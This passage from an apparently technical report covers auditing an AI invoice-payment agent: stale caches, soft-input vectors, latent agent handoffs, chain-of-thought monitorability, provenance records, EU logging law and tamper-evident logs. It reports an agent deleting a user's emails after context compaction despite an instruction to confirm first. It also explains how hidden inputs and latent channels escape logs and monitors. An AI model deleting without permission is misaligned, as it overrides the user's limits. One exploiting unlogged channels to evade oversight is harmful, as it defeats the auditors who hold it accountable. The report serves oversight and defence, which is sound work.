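| Fresh and cold runs differ by more than the noise | The rebuild is faulty, and the comparison needs fixing first |

If the agent favours 9023 when the text is present, changing the digits in the draft helps show whether the account number came from there. If the agent now pays the substituted account, the draft supplied the number. If it still pays 9023, the number came from somewhere else, and the draft at most prompted the agent to use it.

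Often nobody will have saved the session's cache, but the auditor can still compare the cold and text-present runs. A customer of a hosted model can also do this through the ordinary interface. If only the text-present run favours 9023, a stale cache containing the draft could have caused the payment. The comparison doesn't show whether the session had such a cache, though a cache identifier in the log might.

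If every run instead favours 4471, that counts against the rejected draft as the cause, but it doesn't establish noninterference, which covers every possible hidden input and every request. A test can easily miss an effect. With Qwen2.5-14B, the stale cache changed the delivery in only one of nine cells, when a tool result gave an imperative instruction, so an auditor who tested only the other eight would have found no problem. On file deletions, the stale cache changed the model's action in four of nine cells.

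More runs help only up to a point. If a harmful cache state occurs at random in one run in a thousand, 300 independent runs have a 74% chance of missing it. Someone who plants a hidden input can make it affect the decision only for a particular supplier or amount, so thousands of runs on other invoices would not reveal it.

Comparing caches can establish more than comparing payments. Zhang and Yang prove that if the state after a rollback equals the state rebuilt from the transcript, the model will behave the same way on every later request. Matching behavior doesn't prove that the states are equal, however. Phi-4 delivered the summary correctly in all nine cells while its cache still contained red-canary. For the invoice agent, a saved cache that matches the rebuilt one would rule out leftover cache content as the source of 9023, whatever the next invoice contained. The caches would have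 to match exactly, or the auditor would have to show that rounding accounts for every difference.

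## Deciding which paths to close, restrict or allow

Once a test shows that a hidden path changed a payment, or could have, the firm has to decide whether the agent should keep that path. The firm can remove the path, restrict it to inputs the firm can check, allow it and record what passes through it, or state in writing that the firm accepts the gap.

A path should be judged by comparing its value to the business with the worst action it could cause. Gligor's policy for covert channels sorted them by speed, which is a poor guide when a single bit can misdirect €18,400. A path that nobody needs should be closed, however little it carries. If the agent needs the path, an exact check is better than a recording because it can stop a bad input before the agent acts on it.

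If the firm can't remove, check or usefully record a path, it should accept the risk in writing. The document should name the path, the actions it could affect, any other controls on those actions, the person who accepted the risk and a date for reconsidering it. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether the firm accepted a gap or overlooked it.

### An exact check for text

If an agent needs only text, its server can close the soft-input path completely. The simplest way is for the server to accept only token IDs, check that each one is in the vocabulary, and look up the vectors itself. The request then has no field in which a client could put a vector.

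Some clients have to send vectors, for example because a proxy converts sensitive text before it leaves the firm. In that case, the server can compare each incoming vector x with the rows of the embedding table E and accept it only if

x = E_t for some token t

The incoming vector and the row must match bit for bit. The server can check this quickly by hashing every row in advance, looking up the hash of each incoming vector, and comparing the full vector with the row it finds. If they match, it logs t. The toy model's soft input (0.4, 0), which printed as token A but redirected the payment, equals neither row, so the server would reject it.

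With either method, the logged IDs and the table determine the input vectors, so the vectors can't add any unlogged influence. If two tokens have identical rows, the log may contain the wrong ID, but the model receives the same vector.

Allowing approximate matches would undo this. A check that ignored only the last bit of each number in a Llama-3.1-8B input vector would leave 4,096 bits free for hidden data, about 124 times what a ten-digit account number needs. The model might not respond to changes that small, but requiring an exact match avoids having to test that. Legitimate vectors can fail an exact check if the client stores its numbers in a different format, so the client should use the server's format or send token IDs.

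The check must run after the last software that can alter the vectors, and the firm should compare its embedding table with the published one. Even then, an instruction planted in ordinary words will pass, because its tokens are genuine. The check also misses adapters, steering vectors and KV caches because they act after the input layer.

### Inputs that match no row

Vectors computed from an image or a recording don't come from the embedding table, so an exact check against the table would reject them all. The server can instead require the original file and convert it itself, so that an auditor can repeat the conversion later. This safeguard is weaker than the table check because it guarantees a recoverable input but places almost no limit on what the input can contain.

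Compressed context also fails, because a soft prompt that stands for several hundred words can't equal the embedding of one token. The server could recompute the soft prompt if it had the original text and the compression software. Customers who have only a provider's encrypted version of a conversation can't recompute it.

Latent handoffs are the hardest case. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which a small trained link turns the sender's hidden states into soft input vectors for the receiver. These vectors have the right shape and arrive at the input layer, but they match no row of the embedding table, and rounding them to the nearest row would discard much of what the link is meant to carry. Other handoffs skip the input layer and insert a KV cache, which has keys and values at every attention layer and no table of permitted entries. A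 server can check an ordinary session's cache by rebuilding it from the tokens, but to check a handoff this way it would have to run the sender again, which would use up much of the time the handoff saved.

### The case for latent handoffs

Proponents of letting agents exchange vectors instead of text argue that text takes more computation. The sender generates the text one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process all of it, which Liu estimates roughly doubles the computation per message. Text also loses information. An agent that writes "4471" leaves out the other account numbers it considered and how likely it thought each one was, whereas a vector can carry all of that.

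Tests on small models show a clear gain in speed. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave five paragraphs to each of two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so that answering a question generally required facts from both sets. The first copy passed on the content of its paragraphs, either as text or as a compressed cache, and the second answered 5,899 questions.

| Method | Exact answers | Word overlap (F1) | Time to first token | Time to full answer |
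|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, up to 50 tokens | 18.8% | 30.8 | 250 ms | 342 ms |
| Text, up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 32.7 | 410 ms | 502 ms |
| Compressed cache | 25.3% | 35.1 | 48 ms | 94 ms |

The cache method produced its first token 8.5 times as fast as the method that used longer text messages, and its answers were more accurate. But Rossi and colleagues had trained the link on the same kind of question, while the models that exchanged text had no such training, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the training.

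Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* that compressing the hidden states their agents exchanged made inference up to 24 times faster while accuracy stayed competitive. They call their work a feasibility study. *See What I See, Know What I Think* tested six pairings of Qwen3 models of different sizes. When both agents read the same input, sending a converted cache was more accurate than sending text on all three benchmarks used in training, and took less estimated computation. When only the sender had read the input, the cache beat both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 comparisons.

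### Do the gains come from the message?

A receiver can score better with a latent handoff without using what the sender put into it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested for this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. That cache has the right format and comes from the same sender, so if the receiver does just as well with it, the content specific to the right question wasn't helping.

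They first made up facts that only the sender saw. Each set linked four invented names to four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. They tried three published handoff methods, with 1,500 trials for each kind of cache:

| Method | Right cache | Cache with irrelevant facts | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, which passes the whole cache | 100% | 24% | 11% |
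| KVComm, which passes selected layers | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| C2C, which converts the cache for a different model | 23% | 21% | 23% |

Guessing would score 25%. On this model, Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS transferred the private facts perfectly and KVComm transferred a little of the information. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with C2C. LatentMAS scored 11%, below chance, when the receiver was given another question's cache, because the receiver relied on that cache and about 64% of its answers matched the other question's answer. An invoice agent that received the cache from another invoice could misdirect a payment in the same way.

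The results were very different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, Cheng and colleagues established that any difference was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported. They found a small advantage for the right cache in only one of the seven, 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. A Mistral model showed no advantage, but its results varied too much to confirm that any difference was smaller than 2.8 points.

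On medical exam questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver relied on having a normal cache, whatever it contained. *Draft-KV* (2026) reports a similar result on another exam benchmark, MMLU-Redux, where communication raised accuracy by 12.29 points, but accuracy was 0.47 points lower with correctly matched messages than with mismatched ones.

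This weakens the accuracy argument for latent messages when both agents can see the same documents. It doesn't undermine the gains in speed, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare latent messages with text ones. If only the sender has seen the invoice, the handoff can be useful because it gives the receiver information it lacks. For the same reason, the handoff's contents can determine which account gets the money, so a firm that keeps it can't treat those contents as a technical detail.

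### The case for readable text

Liu presents the case for latent communication but also gives the main argument against it, that written messages between agents double as an audit log. If an invoice-reading agent writes "pay account 4471" and the paying agent uses 9023, anyone can see where the number changed. With a latent message, the investigator needs extra tools to find out whether the first agent passed on the right account.

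A similar argument applies to the reasoning a model writes for itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning lets people look for an intent to misbehave. They accept that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not last, and they ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that doesn't commit the companies. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

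Written reasoning is useful to an auditor partly because the model needs it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only limited computation before producing its next token, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. These notes become part of the input to every later step. As models become able to do more computation between tokens, they need fewer notes.

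No public evidence shows a deployed frontier model that reasons mainly in vectors. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An anonymous source told the news site *The Information* that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means sending the vectors through some of the same layers more than once before choosing a token. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI maintains that Astra does not think in vectors instead of words.

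Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems, but the amount it can do without writing has grown sharply. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models maths problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives each problem's difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for the earlier models tested.

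Models' reasoning can also become harder to monitor without a new architecture. OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has so far relied on reading its models' reasoning, and it expects this to get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing a move beyond this kind of monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

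*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether architectures that reason in vectors will become dominant. Current systems still communicate with each other and store memories in text, and Taylor warns that storing memories as vectors would make oversight harder. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Winter argues that developers shouldn't give up the ability to scrutinise AI for better performance.

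Unwritten reasoning doesn't by itself make a record incomplete. Recurrent depth adds computation between the recorded input and the next token, but no new input. Someone with the weights and the exact tokens could repeat the computation and get the same probabilities, but would still have no readable reason for the payment. A latent handoff does give the receiver a new input, which an auditor can recover only from a saved copy or by rerunning the sender on its own complete input. A firm that wants explanations as well as complete records has reason to prefer a model that writes down more of its reasoning, even if the firm has closed every unlogged path.

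### What researchers can read from latent agents

The choice between latent and written messages would matter much less if people could read the vectors reliably. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined four agents that passed hidden states to each other while solving maths, science and coding problems. Simple classifiers given only the hidden states could identify almost perfectly which task the agents were working on and which agent had produced a given state. Most of what the four agents represented was redundant, and although their states contained some information about whether the answer was correct, so did those of a single agent working alone.

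A classifier that identifies the invoice reader's state and recognises a payment task still hasn't read the message, because it hasn't found the account number. *HyLaT* (2026) has agents exchange vectors alongside text, and found that the vectors grouped by subject without being labelled. The agents also attended heavily to each other's vectors, but the paper cautions that attention patterns don't establish what caused an answer.

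Better tools for reading internal states are coming. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes the J-lens, a technique Anthropic published in July 2026 for examining part of a Claude model's internal computation. Taylor notes that some companies have started using simple classifiers on internal states in live products, but judges that the more advanced methods aren't yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. A firm deciding today should assume that its investigators won't be able to read a saved vector, though the vector may still be worth keeping for a rerun or for when better tools exist.

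### What a monitor can establish from text alone

A monitor that reads only text can still catch the wrong payment. A simple rule comparing the account in the payment call with the account in the register would have stopped the transfer, whatever caused the error. The monitor should read the call as the payment tool receives it, since text logged earlier may differ from what the tool acts on.

The monitor can also use the same text to establish which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what arguments and results, provided the log includes every call. It can find contradictions between what the agent wrote and what it did. These findings are about the agent's behaviour, so they hold however many unlogged vectors the model received.

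The rule works because the firm knows the right answer in advance. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a useful minimum when the action itself is obviously harmful, but not enough in general. If the merchant were a new supplier with no entry in the register, or if two invoices were due and the firm could afford only one, the agent could make a bad choice that looks reasonable. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing them, will be enough to prevent harm.

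The monitor also cannot show that nothing else influenced the agent. The firm would see a clean transcript whether there was no hidden input or there was one that the log missed. To tell which happened, the firm needs the missing inputs or a controlled rerun.

### Four decisions for the invoice agent

The server should accept supplied vectors only if it can check them. The agent's instructions, register entries and typed invoices are all text, so the firm loses nothing by having its server accept only token IDs. If the firm wants to keep a proxy that sends vectors, the server should compare each vector with the embedding table. Vectors that a proxy has altered to protect privacy would fail this check, so the firm would have to protect the text in some other way.

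Suppose one agent reads each invoice and passes its cache to the agent that pays. The firm should remove this latent handoff. Liu recommends latent messages where the agents work closely together, nobody needs to see the message, the models are compatible and speed is critical. Here, the firm needs to see which account the first agent read, and speed hardly matters. In Rossi and colleagues' test, the cache saved about 0.4 seconds compared with the longest text messages, while the firm's agent handles one invoice every 30 seconds. The cache would save more time with larger models, but this message needs only a supplier, an amount and an account number. Signing the cache would identify its sender, but the firm still couldn't read the account number.

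If the firm had a stronger reason to keep the handoff, it would need to record the cache or everything needed to recreate it. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) mentions that LatentMAS has a debugging mode that produces text alongside the latent messages for people to inspect. That text might help an investigator, but it can't replace the recording because it isn't the input the receiver used.

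**The firm should allow scanned invoices but record them.** Suppliers will keep sending scans, and refusing them would be costly. The firm could convert each scan to text first and log the result, but the conversion might lose stamps, handwritten corrections or the layout of a table. If the agent needs the picture, the firm should send the server the file, never a link or precomputed vectors, and keep the file together with the version of the code that converts it into model input. Because recording can't prevent a bad payment, the firm should also check the account against the register before paying.

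If the firm rents its model, it can store the encrypted reasoning blocks but not read them. Removing them would leave the agent without its reasoning from earlier steps, as the bug in Claude Code did, and would probably make it less reliable. Unless the law requires fuller logs, the finance director could accept this gap in writing for payments to accounts already in the register and require a clerk to approve payments to any other account. Hidden reasoning could still lead the agent to pay the wrong registered supplier or the wrong amount, so the written acceptance should list both risks and limit the size of payment the agent can make alone.

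## Choosing what to record

The firm has decided to let scanned invoices and encrypted reasoning through, so it has to choose what to save about them and every other input. Saving everything the server held in memory would be very expensive and mostly unnecessary. A record is complete if an auditor can recover the conditioning state from it, and recomputing the state counts as recovering it. The firm should therefore record whatever is needed to recompute the state, and store the raw state only when nobody could recompute it.

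### What the rule saves

Llama-3.1-8B shows how much difference this makes. A token ID takes 4 bytes. An input vector has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, which makes 8 KB. The KV cache is much larger, because each of the model's 32 layers stores a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024 numbers for every token:

32 × (1,024 + 1,024) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KB

Suppose the invoice agent processes 10,000 tokens per invoice and pays one invoice every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour day.

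| Stored item | Per token | Per invoice | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 40 KB | 38 MB |
| Input vectors | 8 KB | 82 MB | 79 GB |
| KV cache | 128 KB | 1.3 GB | 1.3 TB |

For ordinary text, the token IDs and the weights determine the cache, so the firm can store 38 MB of token IDs a day instead of 1.3 TB of cache. It also needs one copy of the weights per version, which takes about 16 GB. The middle row matters only if a proxy sends the whole prompt as vectors. A server that checks each vector against the embedding table can log the matching token ID instead, which takes 1/2,048 of the space.

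Recomputing also requires the same adapters, tokenizer file, prompt template and serving software. The firm can archive each version once and record each file's hash, not just its name, for every run.

The rule even covers stale caches if the log records deletions as events. If the log lists every token the server processed, in order, and records that a rejected draft was later removed, an auditor can rebuild the cache with the draft still in it. A log that only copies the current transcript omits the draft. Storing the draft takes 4 bytes per token.

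It makes sense to store more than the rule requires for images. The server's shrunken copy of the colour scan, at 500 by 700 pixels, takes about 1 MB uncompressed, and storing it saves the auditor from tracking down an old version of the resizing code. The firm still needs the original, because an auditor has to compare the two images to find an account number that appears only after shrinking.

The firm cannot recompute some state. When the SGLang bug overwrote one request's cached block with data from another, the first request's token list would not have reflected the change. A proxy may also send vectors and keep no copy of what it made them from, so the firm should save such vectors as they arrive. Saving every cache in case of a bug would take too much storage, but the server could save the cache whenever a payment fails a check, before it frees the memory. Each saved cache takes 1.3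 GB, which is manageable if failures are rare.

### Recording how content moves

Token IDs show what reached the model but not where it came from. If 9023 appeared in the prompt, the auditor would still need to know whether it came from an invoice, an old memory or another agent.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose that the harness write a short record whenever it moves information between four stores. These are the working context (the prompt and its KV cache), the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and the environment, which for the invoice agent includes the supplier register and the payment system. They list eight kinds of transfer:

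| Transfer | What the harness does | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Brings in a document or tool result | Source, trust label, hash, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Loads rules, tool descriptions and memories into the prompt | Hash of each item, reasons for admitting memories |
| Compaction | Replaces old turns with something shorter | Identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, pointer to the original |
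| Memory write | Saves something for later sessions | Source, writer, result of any verification |
| Consolidation | Merges stored memories | Sources, authority, entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | Calls a tool that changes something | Arguments, origin of the inputs, approval, time |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Snapshot IDs tied to the server's cache ID, effects already committed |
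| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | Task, permissions passed on, result returned |

All eight use one record format with six groups of fields:

- the transfer's type, step, session and time, with a hash of the previous record
- the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the approval it relied on
- an identifier, hash and labels for each piece of content that went in
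- the same details for each piece that came out, with pointers to the full text
- the checks the harness ran, and any user instructions still in force
- for actions and rollbacks, the snapshot, cache and session IDs

The approval field includes a count of the times the agent has used the approval. An agent that retries after a crash can act on one approval more than once, and the firm would then pay the merchant twice. The labels record the level of trust the harness assigns to a piece of content and how sensitive that content is. An auditor can follow the content identifiers back from the payment call, through a memory, to the document that first contained the number.

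To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia wrote software that produces these records and ran it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean. The other 120 contained deliberate faults from six families, with 20 runs in each:

- injected instructions accompanied by false claims about their source
- user instructions dropped during compaction
- memories that lost the limits on their use during consolidation
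- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old content in the server's cache
- agents that exceeded the permissions or data rules of the task delegated to them

They compared their records with a log of tool calls alone and with spans, the timed entries that OpenTelemetry uses, one for each operation.

| Record | Faults detected | False alarms on clean runs | Faulty step identified |
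|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans led to false alarms on 42 clean runs because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious. The checks that needed no model missed only instructions that were dropped from a summary without the loss of an exact identifier, and a second model had to look for those.

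Removing fields made the faulty step harder to find. With the complete record, it was correctly identified in 118 runs (98.3%). That share fell to 48.3% without the content identifiers and labels, 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text. These drops are losses of 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to exactly 118. The simplest explanation is that each fault could be found through only one of these groups of fields.

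One would expect this result because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fields. They injected faults that their record was built to catch, while the two ordinary logs had no fields for most of those faults. The ablation is good evidence that an auditor needs cache IDs to spot a rollback that didn't clear the cache. But 98.3% is not an estimate of how many failures the records would catch in a firm's live agents, which Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested.

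They also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness or the model server, and that the operator can't rewrite the stored records. In their threat model, an attacker can control only what the agent reads. For the invoice agent, this includes the paper merchant but excludes staff and intruders who could alter the serving code. The records also don't cover the model's input layer, since none of the six groups of fields includes token IDs, supplied vectors or adapter files. The firm would have to add these.

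Recording transfers is practical because it adds little delay and takes little storage. Across 20,000 test calls, the median delay was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfer types and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, where the software compares identifiers before and after. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, roughly as much as the KV cache for four tokens. These figures exclude the full text and any checks by a second model. Agents that work through screenshots need far more storage, at hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand transfers.

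### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction needs closer attention because it can remove a user's instructions from the model's input while leaving them in the log.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) after a widely reported case in February 2026. An agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers asked an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

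The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so finding an instruction in the record does not show that the model followed it.

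Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Retention was higher in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% on one dataset when the context was 10,000 tokens long. The researchers had built many of the long conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, so retention might differ in a single continuous session. But they also tested 126 real instructions from software projects, using sessions in which coding agents had worked on those projects, and no method kept more than 28.6%.

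Asking for a better summary only partly solves the problem. When the prompt told the compacting model to preserve instructions, the model still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chats. A much more effective method used a small model to read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and add the list to the compacted conversation. This preserved between 90.3% and 95.1% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, the main model's compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

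Such a list is useful to an auditor as well as to the agent. If a clerk told the invoice agent in the morning to pay only accounts in the register, the list would show whether that instruction was still in the prompt when the agent paid 9023. The firm should save the list before and after every compaction, along with the summary. The model that writes the summary chooses its words partly at random, so it may not produce the same summary again from the original text.

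Identifiers are at risk as well as instructions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that merging memories can delete the exact identifier a later action needs, even when the merged memory still does well on tests of general recall. For example, a well-written summary might mention that the merchant's account is in the register but omit the ten-digit account number.

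Replacing old tool results with placeholders is easier to record than summarizing them, because the firm needs to keep only the original text and a list of the edits. Shah and Kathrotia cite coding tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which placeholders worked as well as summaries and cost less.

### What standard telemetry keeps

Most firms will start from whatever their monitoring software already collects. OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls are still marked "Development", so their fields can change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends them to agents, and TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions* lists operations for creating and invoking an agent, planning, and executing a tool. The usual fields cover the model, the call's duration, the token count and the outcome.

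To log the text, a firm has to turn on separate fields for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. A course page, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a pointer in the span. This suits an audit because the firm can protect the text more strictly than the timings. But if the store deletes the text after 30 days and the firm keeps the spans for a year, eleven months of spans will point to deleted text.

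With every content field turned on, the invoice agent's spans would contain its messages and tool calls, but not token IDs, supplied vectors or cache contents. Shah and Kathrotia identify several more gaps at the harness level, including trust labels, instructions dropped in compaction, use counts for approvals, and links between rollbacks and caches. They suggest emitting their records as spans, so a firm could add these fields without replacing its tracing software.

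Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of formats. They rated how well nine existing kinds of record would let an auditor answer six questions, such as where a risk entered and what triggered a dangerous action. Only three of the 54 ratings were full support. They rated ordinary tracing as partial support on all six questions, since an auditor would have to combine it with other sources or infer the missing steps. They rated their own format, a graph that links an agent's goals, context and reasoning to its tools and memories, as full support on all six.

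### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists the purposes of this logging as spotting risks, monitoring the product after release and overseeing its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that fits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control.

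These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products. The duties probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent anyway, because paying suppliers is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Accounting law will require the firm to keep the invoice and the payment record for years, but keeping those doesn't preserve the model's input.

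Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, technical standards provide the detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of the main one, numbered 24970. Its list of what a log "can include" has snapshots of a system's condition, with model state as one example. This optional entry is the closest any of these texts comes to covering what lies below the transcript. According to VDE, the section on required information covers errors, how the system handled them, and context such as times and component IDs.

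Under the draft standard, a risk assessment determines which events to log. The system's documentation must also justify the logging criteria and any limits due to storage or privacy. An auditor could cite this requirement to ask why a firm had left cached state out of its logs. But a short written answer would probably satisfy the standard, and the investigator would still not have the cached state.

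The standard's status is unsettled. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on June 5 that it had reached the final-draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, already refers to an "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its project entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but StandICT.eu's listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still calls it a final draft. A European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is further behind. It went out for comment on May 28, 2026 and is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it does not yet let a firm presume it complies with the Act.

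For high-risk systems, Articles 19 and 26 require organisations to keep only the logs they control. This limit matters most when the model is rented. The firm controls its requests and the responses, but the model's supplier controls the cache and the readable version of a compacted conversation, and the articles put no duty on a company that only supplies the model. A firm running a high-risk agent on a rented model could therefore meet its logging duties even if nobody kept the inputs missing from its logs. A firm that wants those inputs kept has to negotiate that in its contract with the supplier.

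### Privacy and retention

A complete record of the invoice agent would hold its standing instructions and the suppliers' names, bank accounts and letters. Anyone who stole the record could use it to write convincing fake invoices. Some suppliers are people who trade under their own names, so the record would also contain personal data. EU data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, which conflicts with keeping everything an investigator might want. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, although it could help explain an incident.

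Storing numbers instead of text doesn't keep private information out of the record. Anyone can convert token IDs back into text with a public tokenizer file, and a single trained vector can encode more than a thousand words. A cache that lets a model answer questions about an invoice also contains the invoice's private details.

Hashing a short identifier may not keep it secret. There are only ten billion ten-digit account numbers, and a thief with a fast graphics card could hash all of them in under a minute and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest using keyed hashes, which nobody can check without a secret key, for short identifiers and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. If the firm deletes the text, the record is incomplete, because an auditor with only a hash can confirm a guess but can't recover an unknown input.

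Deletion gets harder when the agent has a long-term memory. Shah and Kathrotia want the firm to keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, so that the memory can be traced to its source. If a supplier asks the firm to erase its data, the firm would have to find the memories as well as the conversation. Ding and colleagues describe deletion requests that remove an agent's data from only some of the places where it has spread.

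The firm can reduce the conflict by encrypting each supplier's content under its own key. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable but leaves the times, the unencrypted identifiers and the order of events. An auditor can then no longer recompute the affected runs. The firm should log the date and reason for each deletion so that nobody later mistakes it for a cover-up.

Retention periods can also differ by item. A supplier who hasn't been paid will usually complain within weeks, so 90 days may be enough for a raw cache or a resized image. The firm could keep the token IDs and transfer records for a year and the payment record for as long as accounting law requires. If a complaint arrives, the firm should immediately suspend deletion for the run it concerns.

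### A minimum record for the invoice agent

For a firm that runs its own model, the following would cover most of the paths in the invoice agent's matrix:

| Item | Size per invoice |
|---|---|
| Every token ID the server processed or produced, with all later deletions and rollbacks | About 40 KB |
| The scan as it arrived and as the server resized it | About 1 MB plus the original file |
| Hashes of the weights, adapters, steering vectors, tokenizer file, prompt template and serving software | Under 1 KB |
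| Sampling settings and the model that actually answered | Under 1 KB |
| Transfer records, including approvals and the cache ID | About 10 KB for 20 transfers |
| The summary from each compaction, and the list of instructions before and after it | A few KB |
| The payment call as the payment tool received it | Under 1 KB |
| Any supplied vectors that match no token | 8 KB each |
| The raw KV cache, only after an alarm | 1.3 GB |

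The scan takes up most of the space in an ordinary run, so a firm that needs to save storage should start with the scan. It could compress the resized image losslessly, since even small changes to the pixels would give the auditor a different input from the one the model received.

A firm that rents its model can't save the token IDs or the cache. It should keep the complete request and response for every call, as they left and entered its network, including the encrypted blocks and the list of edits the provider's server made. It should also keep the readable conversation from before each compaction, the provider's request ID and the name of the model that answered. The provider can search its logs for the request ID if the firm asks for help before those logs expire.

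If a rejected draft had caused the payment to 9023, the self-run record would contain the draft's tokens, the moment the harness deleted them, and a cache ID that did not change after the deletion. The auditor could find the account number with an ordinary search, then rebuild the cache with and without the draft.

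## Protecting the record against alteration

If a rejected draft caused the payment to 9023, the main evidence is a short run of tokens in a log on the firm's server. An employee who expected to be blamed could delete them before the auditor arrived. Cryptography can expose the deletion, but each method works only against certain people. The records that Shah and Kathrotia propose, for instance, don't protect against the operator, whom an outside auditor may have reason to suspect.

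### Hashes, chains, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any size into a short number. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. An auditor who records a log's hash on Monday can hash the log again on Friday to see whether anything in it has changed. If the only copy of the hash is stored with the log, though, anyone who edits the log can replace the hash too, so the check can catch disk errors but not deliberate tampering.

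A hash chain links the entries of a log. For each entry xᵢ, the logging software computes

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

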